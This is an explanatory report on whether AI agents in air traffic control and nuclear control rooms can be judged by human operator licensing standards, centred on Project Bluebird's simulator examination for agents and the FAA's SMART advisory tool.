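# Judging AI Agents by Human Operator Standards in Safety-Critical Control Rooms

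## What do control-room operators do, and what do machines do there now?

A control room is a place from which licensed staff monitor and direct a hazardous system in real time. Air traffic controllers and nuclear reactor operators must pass regulated examinations before they may work in one. Until recently only people took those examinations, but researchers have begun to set them for software, most fully in Project Bluebird, a British research programme that put two automated agents through simulator tests drawn from the air traffic controllers' basic course. An agent here is software that chooses and issues control actions itself, whether it is built with hand-written rules, optimisation, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a score) or a language model.

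Judging AI agents by operator standards is appealing because regulators already have a working notion of a competent operator and could hold software to it. How well this works depends on how much of the operator's job the examination tests and which part of that job the software would take over. The example control rooms from here on are an en route air traffic sector and the main control room of a nuclear plant.

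### An en route sector

En route controllers handle aircraft between airports, mostly at cruising height. Each centre divides its airspace into sectors, and two controllers usually share a busy one. One watches the radar display and talks to the pilots. The other plans ahead, agreeing with neighbouring sectors where and at what height each aircraft will cross the boundary. The display shows each aircraft as a symbol labelled with its call sign, height and speed. Controllers can instruct a pilot to climb, descend, turn, change speed or take another route, and the pilot complies unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

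Air traffic controllers' first duty is to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart (separation). In the British basic course, the minimum is 5 nautical miles laterally or 1,000 feet vertically, and either one is enough. Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so they would cover 5 nautical miles in less than twenty seconds.

In July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. One controller in Zurich was working two positions while a colleague rested. He noticed the conflict late and told the passenger jet to descend, seconds before the jet's collision-avoidance system told it to climb. The crew followed the controller. Tower controllers take over from en route staff closer to the ground, where a commercial jet and an Army helicopter collided at Washington in January 2025,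 killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for some of the failures that led to the crash (Kavi and Demirjian, 2026, *F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports*). The FAA both regulates American aviation and runs the country's air traffic control, which raises the question of who checks its software.

### A reactor's main control room

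Unlike air traffic controllers, who handle a stream of aircraft, operators in a nuclear plant's main control room look after one installation. At a US plant, a senior reactor operator must be in the room whenever the reactor is running, and another licensed operator must stay at the controls. Others on the shift look after the turbine and the rest of the plant, and a shift technical advisor supplies engineering judgement when something goes wrong. The operators watch the reactor's power, the temperature, pressure and level of its cooling water, and many alarms. They may move the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the chain reaction, or trip the reactor by inserting all the rods at once to stop it. They may also start and stop pumps, open valves, or send a colleague into the plant to work equipment by hand. Written procedures govern nearly all of this, much more tightly than they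 govern an air traffic controller's choice of heading.

A reactor is still dangerous after a trip because, just after shutdown, the fuel gives off 6 or 7 per cent of its full-power heat, and the crew has to keep it under water. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, the automatic trip worked within seconds, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators took an instrument reading to mean that the system was too full, so they cut back the emergency water supply. Because they misunderstood the plant's condition for more than two hours, about half the core melted.

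A sector controller may have a minute or two to prevent a collision and makes hundreds of small decisions in a shift. A reactor crew changes very little during most shifts, and its hardest task is to work out what is happening when instrument readings seem to conflict. An examination designed for one job would miss much of what the other requires, so examiners in both fields grade by competency, an area of skill such as safety, planning or coordination.

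### Showing, advising, acting

Machines already fill both rooms, and it helps to sort them by what happens if the person does nothing.

A machine that shows information, such as a radar display or a reactor's alarm panel, leaves every decision to the operator and changes nothing itself. A machine that advises also proposes a particular action, such as a new route for a flight, but a person must carry it out.

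A machine acting under supervision carries out the action unless the person watching stops it or takes over. Nuclear plants have long had modest versions of this. For example, an automatic controller adjusts the valves that feed water to the steam generators, and an operator can switch it to manual. Finally, some machines act alone, where no person can usefully intervene in the time available. One is the automatic reactor trip, which compares measurements with fixed limits and inserts the control rods when enough measurements cross their limits. The trip system is not an agent in the sense above, because it has only one action and makes no choices that an operator's examination could grade.

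Regulators have finer scales of automation, but this rough division shows why calling a machine an "advisor" and calling it a "teammate" are different claims that need different tests.

Suppose a flight at 35,000 feet has to descend through the path of another at 33,000. An advisory tool proposes when to start the descent, and the controller checks the proposal and accepts or rejects it. A fair test would measure both how often the advice is right and whether controllers catch it when it is wrong. If nobody checks the advice, even good advice, the machine is in practice making the decision, however the product is labelled.

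Software acting as a teammate would already have issued the descent. The controller, who may be busy with a third aircraft, must now know that another aircraft is about to arrive at 33,000 feet, and must have been able to expect it. The controller and the software form a human-machine team, meaning they share a task and depend on each other's actions to complete it. The software's own decisions need testing, much as a trainee's would. The tester must also find out whether the controller can tell what the software is about to do, redirect it, and take an aircraft back from it without losing track of the others. Testing the software alone can't show this, and a high score for advice is very little evidence of it.

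Researchers run both kinds of test in a digital twin, a simulation built from and checked against data from a real system. There, an agent can let two aircraft get too close without endangering anyone.

### Document assistants at nuclear plants

The AI products that vendors now offer to US nuclear plants are at the bottom of this scale. *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?* (Patel, 2026) starts from the difficulty of finding the right information in the decades of operating experience, technical research and regulatory guidance that the plants have accumulated. The best-known assistant is Neutron Enterprise, from the start-up Atomic Canyon. The Diablo Canyon plant in California adopted it in late 2024 to search its technical documents.

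A tool of this kind doesn't make control decisions, move rods or open valves, so testing it as a reactor operator would not test the work it does. It can still cause harm indirectly if it retrieves a superseded procedure and an engineer trusts it, and the ordinary remedy is to check the document.

### SMART

American air traffic control has gone a step further, with software that gives advice. In June 2026, the FAA announced in *MODERN SKIES* (2026) a 12-year, $875 million contract for two linked systems from Air Space Intelligence, a start-up that already sold planning software to airlines. The first is a new data backbone for the FAA's national command centre, which balances the number of flights against the capacity of airports and airspace. The second, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), looks for congestion before aircraft take off and proposes changes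 to schedules and routes.

SMART began operating on 21 September with flights at Washington's three main airports. Three days earlier, Kavi and Demirjian had written that nationwide deployment was expected by 2028. The FAA extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centres on 10 November.

SMART draws on about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. According to Pope's *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (2026), FAA specialists in Washington review the output and send scheduling recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The centre forwards them to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), which reproduces an Ars Technica report, attributes that decision to local controllers. Pope's account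 seems more likely to be right, since the company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, has described SMART as a tool for the traffic managers who oversee national airspace.

Weather is the clearest example of how SMART helps planners. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026), an Associated Press report, explains that the FAA now closes stormy airspace in large rectangles, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could safely use. SMART forecasts how the weather will affect traffic over time, so planners can keep more of the sky open. A controller in the example sector would see the effect only indirectly, when a flight arrives by a different route or ten minutes earlier.

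The FAA justifies its SMART tool on grounds of efficiency. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, called the present system "woefully unorganized" in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), because no facility can see all the national traffic in one picture. In its fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the FAA describes the tool as a "planning layer" beside existing systems and says controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Buckendorf says the AI does the computation and the human operator is "the decider".

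According to the FAA, SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights by 10 November. On average, each was 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. The benefit is real but small, at fewer than four flights a day over fifty days and about 30 hours of flying time in all. These figures also don't measure safety. It would be more useful to know how many recommendations the specialists and managers rejected, and why, because the whole defence of SMART is that people check its output.

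Critics have mostly objected to how the system was being checked. On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress wrote to the FAA asking it to suspend the Washington trial until it had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standard SMART would have to meet before it went national (Ryan, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, 2026). Ninety days from the launch would have ended on 20 December, but the FAA expanded the system on day 50, and its announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. The controllers' union complains that the agency did not consult it on design, testing or implementation (BigGo Finance, *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers*, 2026).

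In a separate request for an audit, House Democrats warned that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information" or interfere with controllers' judgement. The worry about hallucination comes from experience with chatbots and may not apply to SMART. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has said that the department's tools differ from the advanced general-purpose models behind most public alarm (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). Still, a forecasting system can be wrong without hallucinating, and the way to settle the matter is to publish the validation. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote that they had received no "substantive information" showing that the system had been properly validated before it went national. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) adds that they asked what would keep traffic moving if SMART failed, and raised reports of retaliation against FAA staff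 who had questioned the pace of the rollout.

Three days after the expansion, a communications failure grounded flights across the country for more than four hours. Officials traced it to ageing equipment. The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause, saying the platform feeds nothing directly into the air traffic control system.

### ARGOS, and whether anything yet decides for controllers

ARGOS, a prototype from Eurocontrol, does work closer to the controller's own. Eurocontrol is the European air traffic organisation, and its Maastricht centre handles upper airspace over the Low Countries and north-west Germany. SMART rearranges traffic before departure, whereas ARGOS works on aircraft already in the sector. It looks for conflicts and computes clearances, the instructions a controller would otherwise devise. The longer-term aim is for software to handle routine flights while controllers keep the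 difficult ones. Software that did this would be acting under supervision and would be an agent in the full sense. Ortutay and Funk write that Eurocontrol has a system in testing, but they do not name ARGOS.

In January 2026 a researcher stated that no operational system automated controllers' decisions. Based on the public evidence about SMART and ARGOS, that is still true in early December. SMART is in operation, but it only advises traffic managers. ARGOS could take over some of a controller's decisions but is still a prototype. The researcher's statement covers only controllers' decisions, however. Software now influences which aircraft reach an American sector and when, and the controller who receives them has no part in that choice.

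## How are human operators certified?

Regulators license operators in both control rooms in stages, rather than by a single examination. Passing a stage gives a person only limited permission to start the next course, to handle live traffic with an instructor alongside, or, at the end, to work in one named sector or plant. Project Bluebird took its tests for software from the controllers' basic course, so it matters how much of a controller's certification comes after that course.

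### The law behind the controllers' course

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) licenses British air traffic controllers under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/340* (2015), which the United Kingdom kept after leaving the European Union. On a basic course, a trainee must score at least 75 per cent in each theory examination and then satisfy an assessor on a simulator in thirteen areas, including using approved phraseology, detecting potential conflicts, applying separation and deciding what to do first. The trainee must show the required performance "consistently", along with "the behaviour required for safe operations", but the regulation does not define a score for either.

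CAP 794, the CAA's *Air Traffic Controllers* (2020), lists the British material that a course must add to the European syllabus. For example, a pilot making an emergency descent would normally turn away from the assigned route, but British airspace is so crowded that pilots there should stay on it if they can. A controller who expected the turn would move the wrong aircraft out of the way. CAP 794 also sets the minimum traffic for the final simulator tests of each advanced course.

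NATS, the company that runs Britain's en route air traffic control, turns these requirements into objectives for its own college. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, by Carvell, Thomas and colleagues on the Project Bluebird team (2026), describes an internal index that matches each legal requirement to a teaching method and an assessment method. Thirty-nine of the objectives require a practical test, and written and oral examinations cover the rest, such as aviation law.

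These objectives are still rather general. One college objective, "Identify separation problems", corresponds to the regulation's "detecting potential conflicts between aircraft", but an instructor can't tell from it what to look for. A training manual from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, is more specific because it describes behaviour an observer can see. A competent controller predicts how the traffic will develop, identifies the aircraft that will interact, checks that an instruction is producing the intended separation, and changes it if not. Carvell and colleagues drew heavily on the manual when deciding which parts of the job to test in software.

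### From the classroom to a rating

NATS picks its trainees with aptitude tests and interviews. At this stage, the law mainly requires that anyone who goes on to hold a student licence be at least 18, medically fit and able to work in English.

Trainees begin with Area Basic, a five-month course that combines classroom teaching with about 30 simulator exercises. The trainee watches a radar display, speaks to a "pseudo-pilot" who plays the pilots, and records each instruction on paper strips. The exercises take place in Medway, a fictional sector that the college designed to produce difficult situations. After every practice (formative) exercise, an instructor grades the trainee on six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors, which includes attitude to training and resilience after a mistake.

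The examination (summative) exercises are new to the trainee. No total mark is enough to pass. An observer writes a report on each exercise, giving evidence for every grade, and a certified assessor then reads the reports together. The college expects nearly full marks, and the assessor looks into every shortfall. A small isolated slip is unlikely to fail a trainee, but the same flaw in several exercises may well do so. Trainees must also be satisfactory in every competency, so good planning can't make up for weak safety.

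Someone who passes Area Basic may not yet control aircraft. They must next take a course leading to a rating, which states the type of service the holder can provide. For the en route sector in the last section, this is the area control surveillance rating, which covers en route control with radar. The CAA's current licensing guidance, *Air Traffic Controllers* (CAP 2331, 2024), requires a rating course to include at least five summative exercises, all of which the trainee must complete. Under CAP 794, each area exercise lasts at least 35 minutes and builds up to 11 aircraft on the frequency, with four conflicts at least once. The tests also cover emergencies, and CAP 794 calls teamwork "an essential element" of the assessment.

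To keep the exercises secret, the CAA guidance bars colleges from letting trainees practise them or close copies of them, or play the pilots while somebody else takes them. It also allows only two attempts at a written or oral examination during a course. A trainee who fails the practical assessment fails the course, but may try again after repeating whatever part the college thinks necessary. After a second failure, the trainee must restart the course.

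Assessors need their own qualification and at least two years' experience in the rating they assess, except on the basic course, where any rating will do. They must stand aside if they have an interest in the result. The assessor must be present for at least 10 per cent of the summative exercises. Trained report writers can observe the others, so the final judgement depends a good deal on the quality of their reports.

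### Live traffic and the unit endorsement

Trainees who pass the rating course can apply for a student licence, which allows them to control real aircraft under supervision. They first learn the procedures of the centre where they will work, with extra preparation if its traffic is dense and complex. Then they take over a live position beside an instructor who has used the same rating for at least two years and worked that position for at least the past six months. The CAA's earlier guidance, *Air Traffic Controllers* (CAP 1251, 2018), made the instructor responsible for the safety of the service the student provided.

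This period ends with another assessment, which has a practical part and an oral examination. It is conducted by a CAA inspector, or by an assessor under a board chair, who checks that the traffic was heavy and complex enough to be representative. The chair tries to sit away from the candidate during the practical part, and the chair and the assessor must agree before the candidate can pass. A qualified controller stays ready to step in. Under CAP 1251, which the CAA has since withdrawn, candidates could not show their competence on a simulator at this stage without the CAA's approval.

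A candidate who passes receives a full licence with a unit endorsement, which authorises the holder to work a specific sector, group of sectors or position. A controller with twenty years on one sector still needs a new endorsement to work an unfamiliar one alone. If a candidate fails, the CAA may raise findings against the organisation that trained them.

The endorsement lasts for three years at most. To extend it, the controller has to work a minimum number of hours, take refresher training and pass a competence assessment in the final three months. Each centre also sets a limit, of no more than 90 days, on how long a controller can go without working the sector. Anyone who has not used a rating for four years must go back to a training college for assessment before retraining.

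Controllers also need current medical and English proficiency certificates. They may not work when fatigue, illness, alcohol or drugs could endanger aircraft. If they doubt that they can work safely, they must stop and tell their employer, and an employer with the same doubt can stand them down. The regulation's term for this is "provisional inability". It can apply even when every certificate is current and the controller has done nothing wrong.

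### Licensing a reactor operator

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators under Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 55). Its examiners use a manual called NUREG-1021. Each licence is for a particular plant, so an operator who moves to another plant needs a new one. The company that runs the plant trains its candidates, commonly for eighteen months to two years, and decides whom to put forward. Before applying, a candidate must carry out at least five significant control actions that change the reactor's power, either on the plant or on a suitable simulator.

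The written examination for a reactor operator has 75 multiple-choice questions about the candidate's own plant. Candidates for a senior licence answer 25 more. The pass mark is 80 per cent. Examiners may not round a score up to reach it (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026, *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*).

A two-part operating test follows. In the walk-through, an examiner takes one candidate through a series of separate tasks, some at the controls and some in the plant. In the plant, the candidate finds the right valve or switch and explains how to work it, without touching it. Some tasks include a fault that makes the usual method fail, so the candidate has to find another. The candidate needs to complete about 80 per cent of the tasks correctly.

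Candidates take the other part together, as a crew in a simulator of their own control room. A typical scenario starts with an instrument failure, adds a broken pump or valve, and ends in a serious accident. Examiners grade each person separately, on a three-point scale, for skills such as diagnosing the fault, following procedures, operating the control boards and communicating. Part 55 also requires candidates to show that they can function within the control-room team. Grading individuals in a crew is awkward because a colleague's performance can make a candidate look better or worse than they are. Examiners reduce the problem by running more than one scenario and moving the candidates between positions.

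The licence lasts six years, during which operators must follow a requalification programme that repeats at least every two years. The programme includes a comprehensive written examination, as well as an operating test every year. On the simulator, graders now judge the crew as well as its members, and a crew that fails must retrain before it goes back on shift. Operators must also work at least five 12-hour shifts or seven 8-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short must spend 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction before they can resume their duties. A doctor examines each operator every two years.

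### The Generic Fundamentals Examination

Until recently, candidates had to pass a separate theory exam, the Generic Fundamentals Examination (GFE), before taking the plant's own exam. The GFE had 50 multiple-choice questions on components, reactor theory and thermodynamics, with different versions for the two main types of American reactor. Researchers now use past GFE exams to test language models.

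According to Hwang and colleagues, the NRC took 40 of the exam's 50 questions directly from public question banks, adapted five more from the banks and wrote five new ones. Forty out of 50 is exactly 80 per cent, so a candidate who had memorised the whole bank could have passed without answering any new or adapted questions. Each bank holds more than 2,100 questions, and few people could memorise that many without learning some physics, but the exam alone was still fairly weak evidence of understanding. It also left out any particular plant's rules, operating limits and emergency procedures.

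Candidates last sat the GFE in September 2021, and the NRC ended the programme on 16 March 2022. Operators still have to know the theory. The plant's own written examination now includes a few questions on reactor theory and thermodynamics, and the companies teach and test the rest during training. Passing an old GFE paper therefore meets a requirement that the NRC no longer sets in that form. Even when the NRC required the GFE, passing it was only one step towards a licence to operate a reactor.

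### Do examiners agree with each other?

Certification relies heavily on expert judgement, so two instructors watching the same trainee should give similar grades. Carvell and colleagues tested whether they do by replaying 19 half-hour runs, some by trainees and some by software, to instructors from the college. At least seven instructors graded each run independently.

The mean Spearman's rho, which measures how similarly two people rank the same performances, was 0.59 on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Kendall's W, which measures agreement across a whole panel from 0 to 1, was 0.64. The two figures express nearly the same result, because with m raters the mean rho equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1). Seven raters with a W of 0.64 would have a mean rho of 0.58. The researchers also shuffled each instructor's grades many times to estimate chance agreement,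 and the real figures were well above it. Instructors graded software about as consistently as they graded people.

That is decent agreement for such a complicated skill, but a borderline trainee could still satisfy one instructor and not another. A harsh examiner and a lenient one may also rank trainees in the same order but draw the pass line in different places, which a measure based on rankings would miss. Carvell and colleagues partly address this by reporting similar results from a measure that penalises such differences. They don't report how often two assessors would have disagreed about a pass, which a trainee would most want to know. Their framework also excludes communication and human factors, and I would be surprised if agreement were any better there.

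If each instructor's grades have a reliability of 0.59, the average of three instructors' grades for the same run would have a reliability of about 0.81, by the Spearman-Brown formula. This is a good reason for an assessor to weigh reports from several exercises, though the benefit is greatest when different people write them.

Consistency is harder to achieve in live training, where every trainee handles different traffic. *Development of Performance Standards (FAA)*, from the American Institutes for Research, describes the organization's work on common standards for instructors who rate American controllers during on-the-job training. The standards set out what a trainee should know and be able to do at each stage, partly so that the FAA can decide sooner what to do about struggling trainees.

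### Do the scores predict performance at work?

Examiners could agree perfectly and still be measuring the wrong thing. To check whether a test measures the right thing, researchers have to follow people from the test into the job. The best-known American evidence of this kind concerns a selection test, not a training examination. In 2013, Dana Broach and colleagues at the FAA studied whether scores on the agency's aptitude battery had predicted which of 1,950 controllers hired between 2007 and 2009 would become fully certified. The correlation was 0.127, or 0.188 after correcting for the absence of low-scoring applicants, who were never hired.

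On those figures, the score explains only 2 to 4 per cent of the variation in who succeeded. This is weaker evidence against the test than it seems, because certification also depends on the difficulty of the trainee's assigned facility and the quality of its instructors, and earlier studies found a much stronger link between the scores and the measured performance of working controllers. A simulator examination should predict better than an aptitude test because it resembles the job far more closely. For the British course, it would be useful to compare how many trainees went on to earn a unit endorsement among those who passed Area Basic comfortably and those who barely passed.

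Pass rates don't show which certification is harder either. Roughly nine in ten candidates pass the NRC's initial examination, while about two-thirds of students pass the FAA's controller academy. But power companies screen out weak candidates before the NRC examines them, whereas much of the FAA's screening happens at the academy, where failures count in the pass rate.

After a trainee passes in the simulator, the CAA still requires months of supervised work and then a second assessment at the working position. This suggests that regulators don't fully trust a simulator pass to predict whether someone can work alone.

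### What else a licence rests on

A recital in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/340* describes air traffic controllers as people "whose competence is demonstrated by a licence". The examination is only one of the grounds for issuing that licence. Supervised work exposes trainees to situations that their exercises did not include, and it lasts for enough shifts to reveal bad habits. Later checks can catch skills that have faded or no longer fit the sector because its routes and procedures have changed.

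Fitness for duty is separate from skill. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on shift. They had passed their licensing examinations, but no written or simulator test would have revealed the problem. American plants now run random drug and alcohol tests and limit working hours, and supervisors watch for signs that someone is unfit to work.

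Operators are licensed individually, and they can lose their licence and their livelihood for conduct that an examiner never saw. The NRC fined individual operators at Peach Bottom as well as the company. People other than the operator can also be held responsible. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the company that ran the Zurich centre, including managers, for their part in it.

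## How was a controllers' course turned into a test for AI agents?

Project Bluebird used only the first stage of a controller's certification, the five-month Area Basic course, and rebuilt its simulator exercises for AI agents. Carvell and colleagues call this version Machine Basic Training (MBT). NATS developed it with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. According to NATS's *Project Bluebird*, more than 40 experts from the three organisations work on the wider project.

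### Why the researchers borrowed a course

Researchers have been trying to automate air traffic control for more than fifty years, first with hand-written rules and more recently with deep reinforcement learning. Carvell and colleagues think progress has been slow in large part because academics simplify the task to suit whichever technique they want to try, so the software learns a different job from the one controllers do.

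Project Bluebird's early work, for example, included a package of practice scenarios called Aviary, whose basic sectors are shaped like an I (one airway), an X (two that cross) or a Y (two that merge). An agent practising on the X has to keep two streams of traffic apart, and its developers can score it by counting how often two aircraft come too close. In a real sector, a controller also has to deliver each flight to the next sector at an agreed height, keep it inside the boundary, and allow for a heavy jet that climbs slowly. The controller does this without knowing the exact wind or how fast a given pilot will descend. Richard Cannon of NATS told Karp and Iannotta, journalists writing for *Aerospace America*, that the agents can't operate in "some synthetic, rarefied, simplified world".

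The complaint describes the research well but explains the lack of working systems less convincingly. Carvell and colleagues can point to ARGOS, the Eurocontrol prototype, which has come closest to operation and relies on heuristics instead of the latest AI techniques. But Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), members of the same team, give another reason in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*. They write that the "most significant barrier to operational use" is the very high level of assurance that such a safety-critical job demands. An agent trained on perfectly realistic traffic would still face that barrier. The course is useful either way because, although it is much simpler than live traffic, people who train controllers decided what to simplify.

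### What the test covers

To adapt the course, the team held 15 workshops over a year with working controllers and college instructors. They started from the 39 objectives that the college tests on its simulator and broke them down into more specific behaviour, such as issuing clearances in good time. They wanted to keep as much of the course as possible, but dropped objectives that would complicate an agent's design and were not part of the core task of resolving conflicts and controlling traffic.

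Carvell and colleagues list 64 of these finer criteria in an appendix. By competency, they divide like this:

| Competency | In scope | Partly in scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Controlling | 19 | 1 | 6 |
| Planning | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Coordination | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Communication | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Human factors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 39 | 3 | 22 |

The 39 criteria in scope are not the college's 39 objectives, which cover all six competencies. The matching numbers seem to be a coincidence.

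Safety here requires ensured separation, which means that aircraft will stay at least the minimum distance apart even if the controller issues no further instruction. Suppose again that a flight at 35,000 feet has to descend through the path of another at 33,000. A controller could clear it straight down to 31,000 after calculating that the two will pass 7 miles apart, but they may pass much closer if the pilot starts down late or the wind is stronger than forecast. Under the method taught at the college, the controller would clear the flight to 34,000 feet first, and lower once the other aircraft is out of the way.

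Controlling covers how to turn, climb and descend aircraft, taking into account what each type can do. Planning covers spotting conflicts early and preparing for them. Coordination covers making agreements with neighbouring sectors and keeping them.

Some of the criteria in scope fit people better than software. One requires the candidate to maintain focus as traffic varies. Another requires it to take responsibility for its performance by finding and fixing its own errors. An instructor can see on a radar display whether an agent corrects a bad heading, but not whether it bears responsibility in the way a licensed controller does.

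The test includes wind, but developers can switch it off for an agent that can't handle it. Good control is easier in still air, so a grade means little unless the developers state whether the wind was on.

### What the test leaves out

Communication lost nearly all its criteria because an agent in MBT sends each instruction to the simulator as text in a fixed format. It never has to speak clearly, choose its words or check a read-back, in which the pilot repeats the instruction and the controller listens for mistakes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study that imagines a live trial of a Project Bluebird agent, points out that read-backs also let other controllers on the frequency follow events and help the controller keep track of the traffic.

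Leaving out the radio also makes the controlling easier, because the simulator lets an agent send several instructions at once, whereas only one person at a time can talk on a real frequency. If five aircraft need to turn, and each instruction and reply takes eight seconds, the fifth pilot waits about half a minute for an instruction. A jet at 480 knots covers more than 4 nautical miles in that time.

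The coordination grade covers less than its name suggests. The exercises set the height at which each aircraft must leave the sector, and the agent has to achieve it. The agent doesn't agree a different height with the next sector by voice, work with that sector to resolve a conflict, or give a radar handover, in which one controller identifies an aircraft to another before passing it on. One criterion in scope concerns revising an agreement that the agent can't meet, but the course designers intended every exit height to be achievable, so the agent should seldom need to do this.

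Trainees also keep their own flight strips and mark conflicts on them, so that a colleague taking over the position can read the plan. In MBT, the simulator fills in the strips. MBT has no criteria for human factors, though Carvell and colleagues say that working out what human factors should mean for a machine will be a critical part of their future work.

These are largely the skills a teammate needs. The omissions are reasonable in a first test of whether an agent can manage traffic by itself, and Carvell and colleagues acknowledge them. But they also say that the framework lays the foundations for human-machine teaming, and MBT supports that claim only indirectly. An agent that uses the techniques taught at the college should be easier for a controller to predict, but the test does not check whether controllers can predict it.

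### How an agent takes the examination

An agent prepares on copies of the college's practice exercises and can repeat them as often as its developers like. The exercises run on BluebirdDT, the project's digital twin, which can simulate a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, according to Pepper and colleagues. A 30-minute exercise then takes 36 seconds, so one computer could run 2,400 in a day. A trainee does about 30 in five months. With so much practice, an agent could overfit to those exercises, so hidden examinations matter even more for software than for people.

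The examination has three 30-minute exercises that the agent has not seen, and an instructor watches. It runs in real time, and the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up, Cannon explains in *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers.

The instructors learn beforehand which parts of the usual course to ignore, so they know that they are grading software. After each run, the instructor writes a report with a grade for each competency:

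- "Fully achieved" is the standard expected of a trainee in most areas.
- "Mostly achieved" allows for some minor errors.
- "Partly achieved" means significant errors and cause for concern.
- "Not achieved" means major errors or a lack of technique.

As on the human course, a separate certified assessor then reads the reports together and rates the agent satisfactory or unsatisfactory in each competency. An agent must be satisfactory in all four competencies that MBT grades. The written reports also help developers, who can learn what to change from a criticism but often can't from a number.

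The agents' assessment is less independent than the trainees' examination. NATS helps to develop the agents and also runs the college that grades them, and the college's initial training manager co-wrote the paper. An assessor with a similar interest in a trainee would have to withdraw. The assessors showed no sign of leniency in the first round, when their verdicts were mostly unfavourable, but an agent close to passing would need an outside assessor.

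The examination exercises may not have stayed hidden either. The developers revised one agent and entered it again seven months later. Carvell and colleagues refer to "the 3 summative exercises used to assess the agents", which suggests that both rounds used the same three. If so, the developers had read detailed reports on those exercises before the second attempt. Testing the revised agent on new exercises would remove this doubt.

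Researchers elsewhere can't repeat the test because the exercises are NATS's intellectual property. Project Bluebird has since released *BluebirdATC*, an open-source version of the twin, with a competition for agents. Anyone can now use it to build an agent for simulated en route traffic.

### How well the instructors agreed

In the grading study from the last section, at least seven instructors judged each of 19 runs. Agreement among the instructors had a mean Spearman's rho of 0.59 and a Kendall's W of 0.64.

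Spearman's rho compares two instructors at a time. Suppose each ranks *n* runs from best to worst, and *d* is the number of places between their two rankings of the same run. Then

rho = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

With 19 runs, a rho of 0.59 means that two instructors typically rank the same run about five positions apart (the root mean square of *d*). If they ranked at random, the typical gap would be nearly eight positions. These figures are rough because the four grades produce many ties.

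Kendall's W measures agreement across the whole panel. Each run's total is the sum of the positions that the seven instructors give it. If they agree perfectly, the best run has a total of 7 and the worst 133, with the rest evenly spaced between. If they rank at random, the totals cluster around 70. W is the spread of the actual totals, measured by their squared distances from the average, divided by the largest spread possible. Random rankings by seven people give a W of about 0.14 on average, so 0.64 is slightly closer to chance than it looks.

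Carvell and colleagues conclude that there is "strong agreement among the assessors", which is a little generous. Researchers have no universal scale for W, but 0.64 falls short of "strong" on several scales in use. *Identification of Behavior Change Techniques and Engagement Strategies*, a study about designing an app to reduce drinking, treats 0.5 as moderate and 0.7 as strong. *Development and analysis of quality assessment tools*, which deals with information for patients, reserves "strong" for values above 0.8. *Factors that favor or hinder the acquisition of a digital culture*, the most lenient of the three, would call 0.64 "good". A description between moderate and good seems right for a skill this complicated.

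The other evidence in the paper doesn't justify the stronger word. The test with shuffled grades showed only that the agreement was not due to chance, and even weak agreement can pass such a test. For example, in *An expert-informed framework of school conditions potentially supporting adolescent physical activity habits*, 16 experts rated the importance of various measures, and their agreement had a W of just 0.115 but a p-value of 0.002.

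The paper also charts how far each instructor's grade was from the most common grade for the same performance. These charts make agreement look better than it is. By definition, more instructors chose the most common grade than any other, so the tallest bar would be at zero difference even if everyone had graded at random.

The more important result for MBT is that the instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded trainees, since the software's unfamiliar behavior could have been hard to grade. Nineteen runs are too few to rule out a modest difference in consistency.

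### How closely the twin copies the college

BluebirdDT simulates two kinds of airspace: the real airspace of the London Area Control Centre, where NATS has data on more than 20 million flights since 2016, and Medway. Controllers have helped make the twin more realistic by telling the team about errors, such as an aircraft entering from the wrong direction or a sector having the wrong shape.

In the real sectors, the twin uses a model that combines the physics of flight with patterns learned from past flights, so that simulated aircraft vary as real ones do. Pepper and colleagues tested its average predictions on Boeing 737-800s descending during one week in 2019. The mean error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard Eurocontrol model. This is a big improvement, but the error is still large for a controller. An aircraft descending 566 feet per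 minute faster than predicted will be 1,000 feet lower than expected in less than two minutes, and 1,000 feet is the minimum vertical separation between aircraft.

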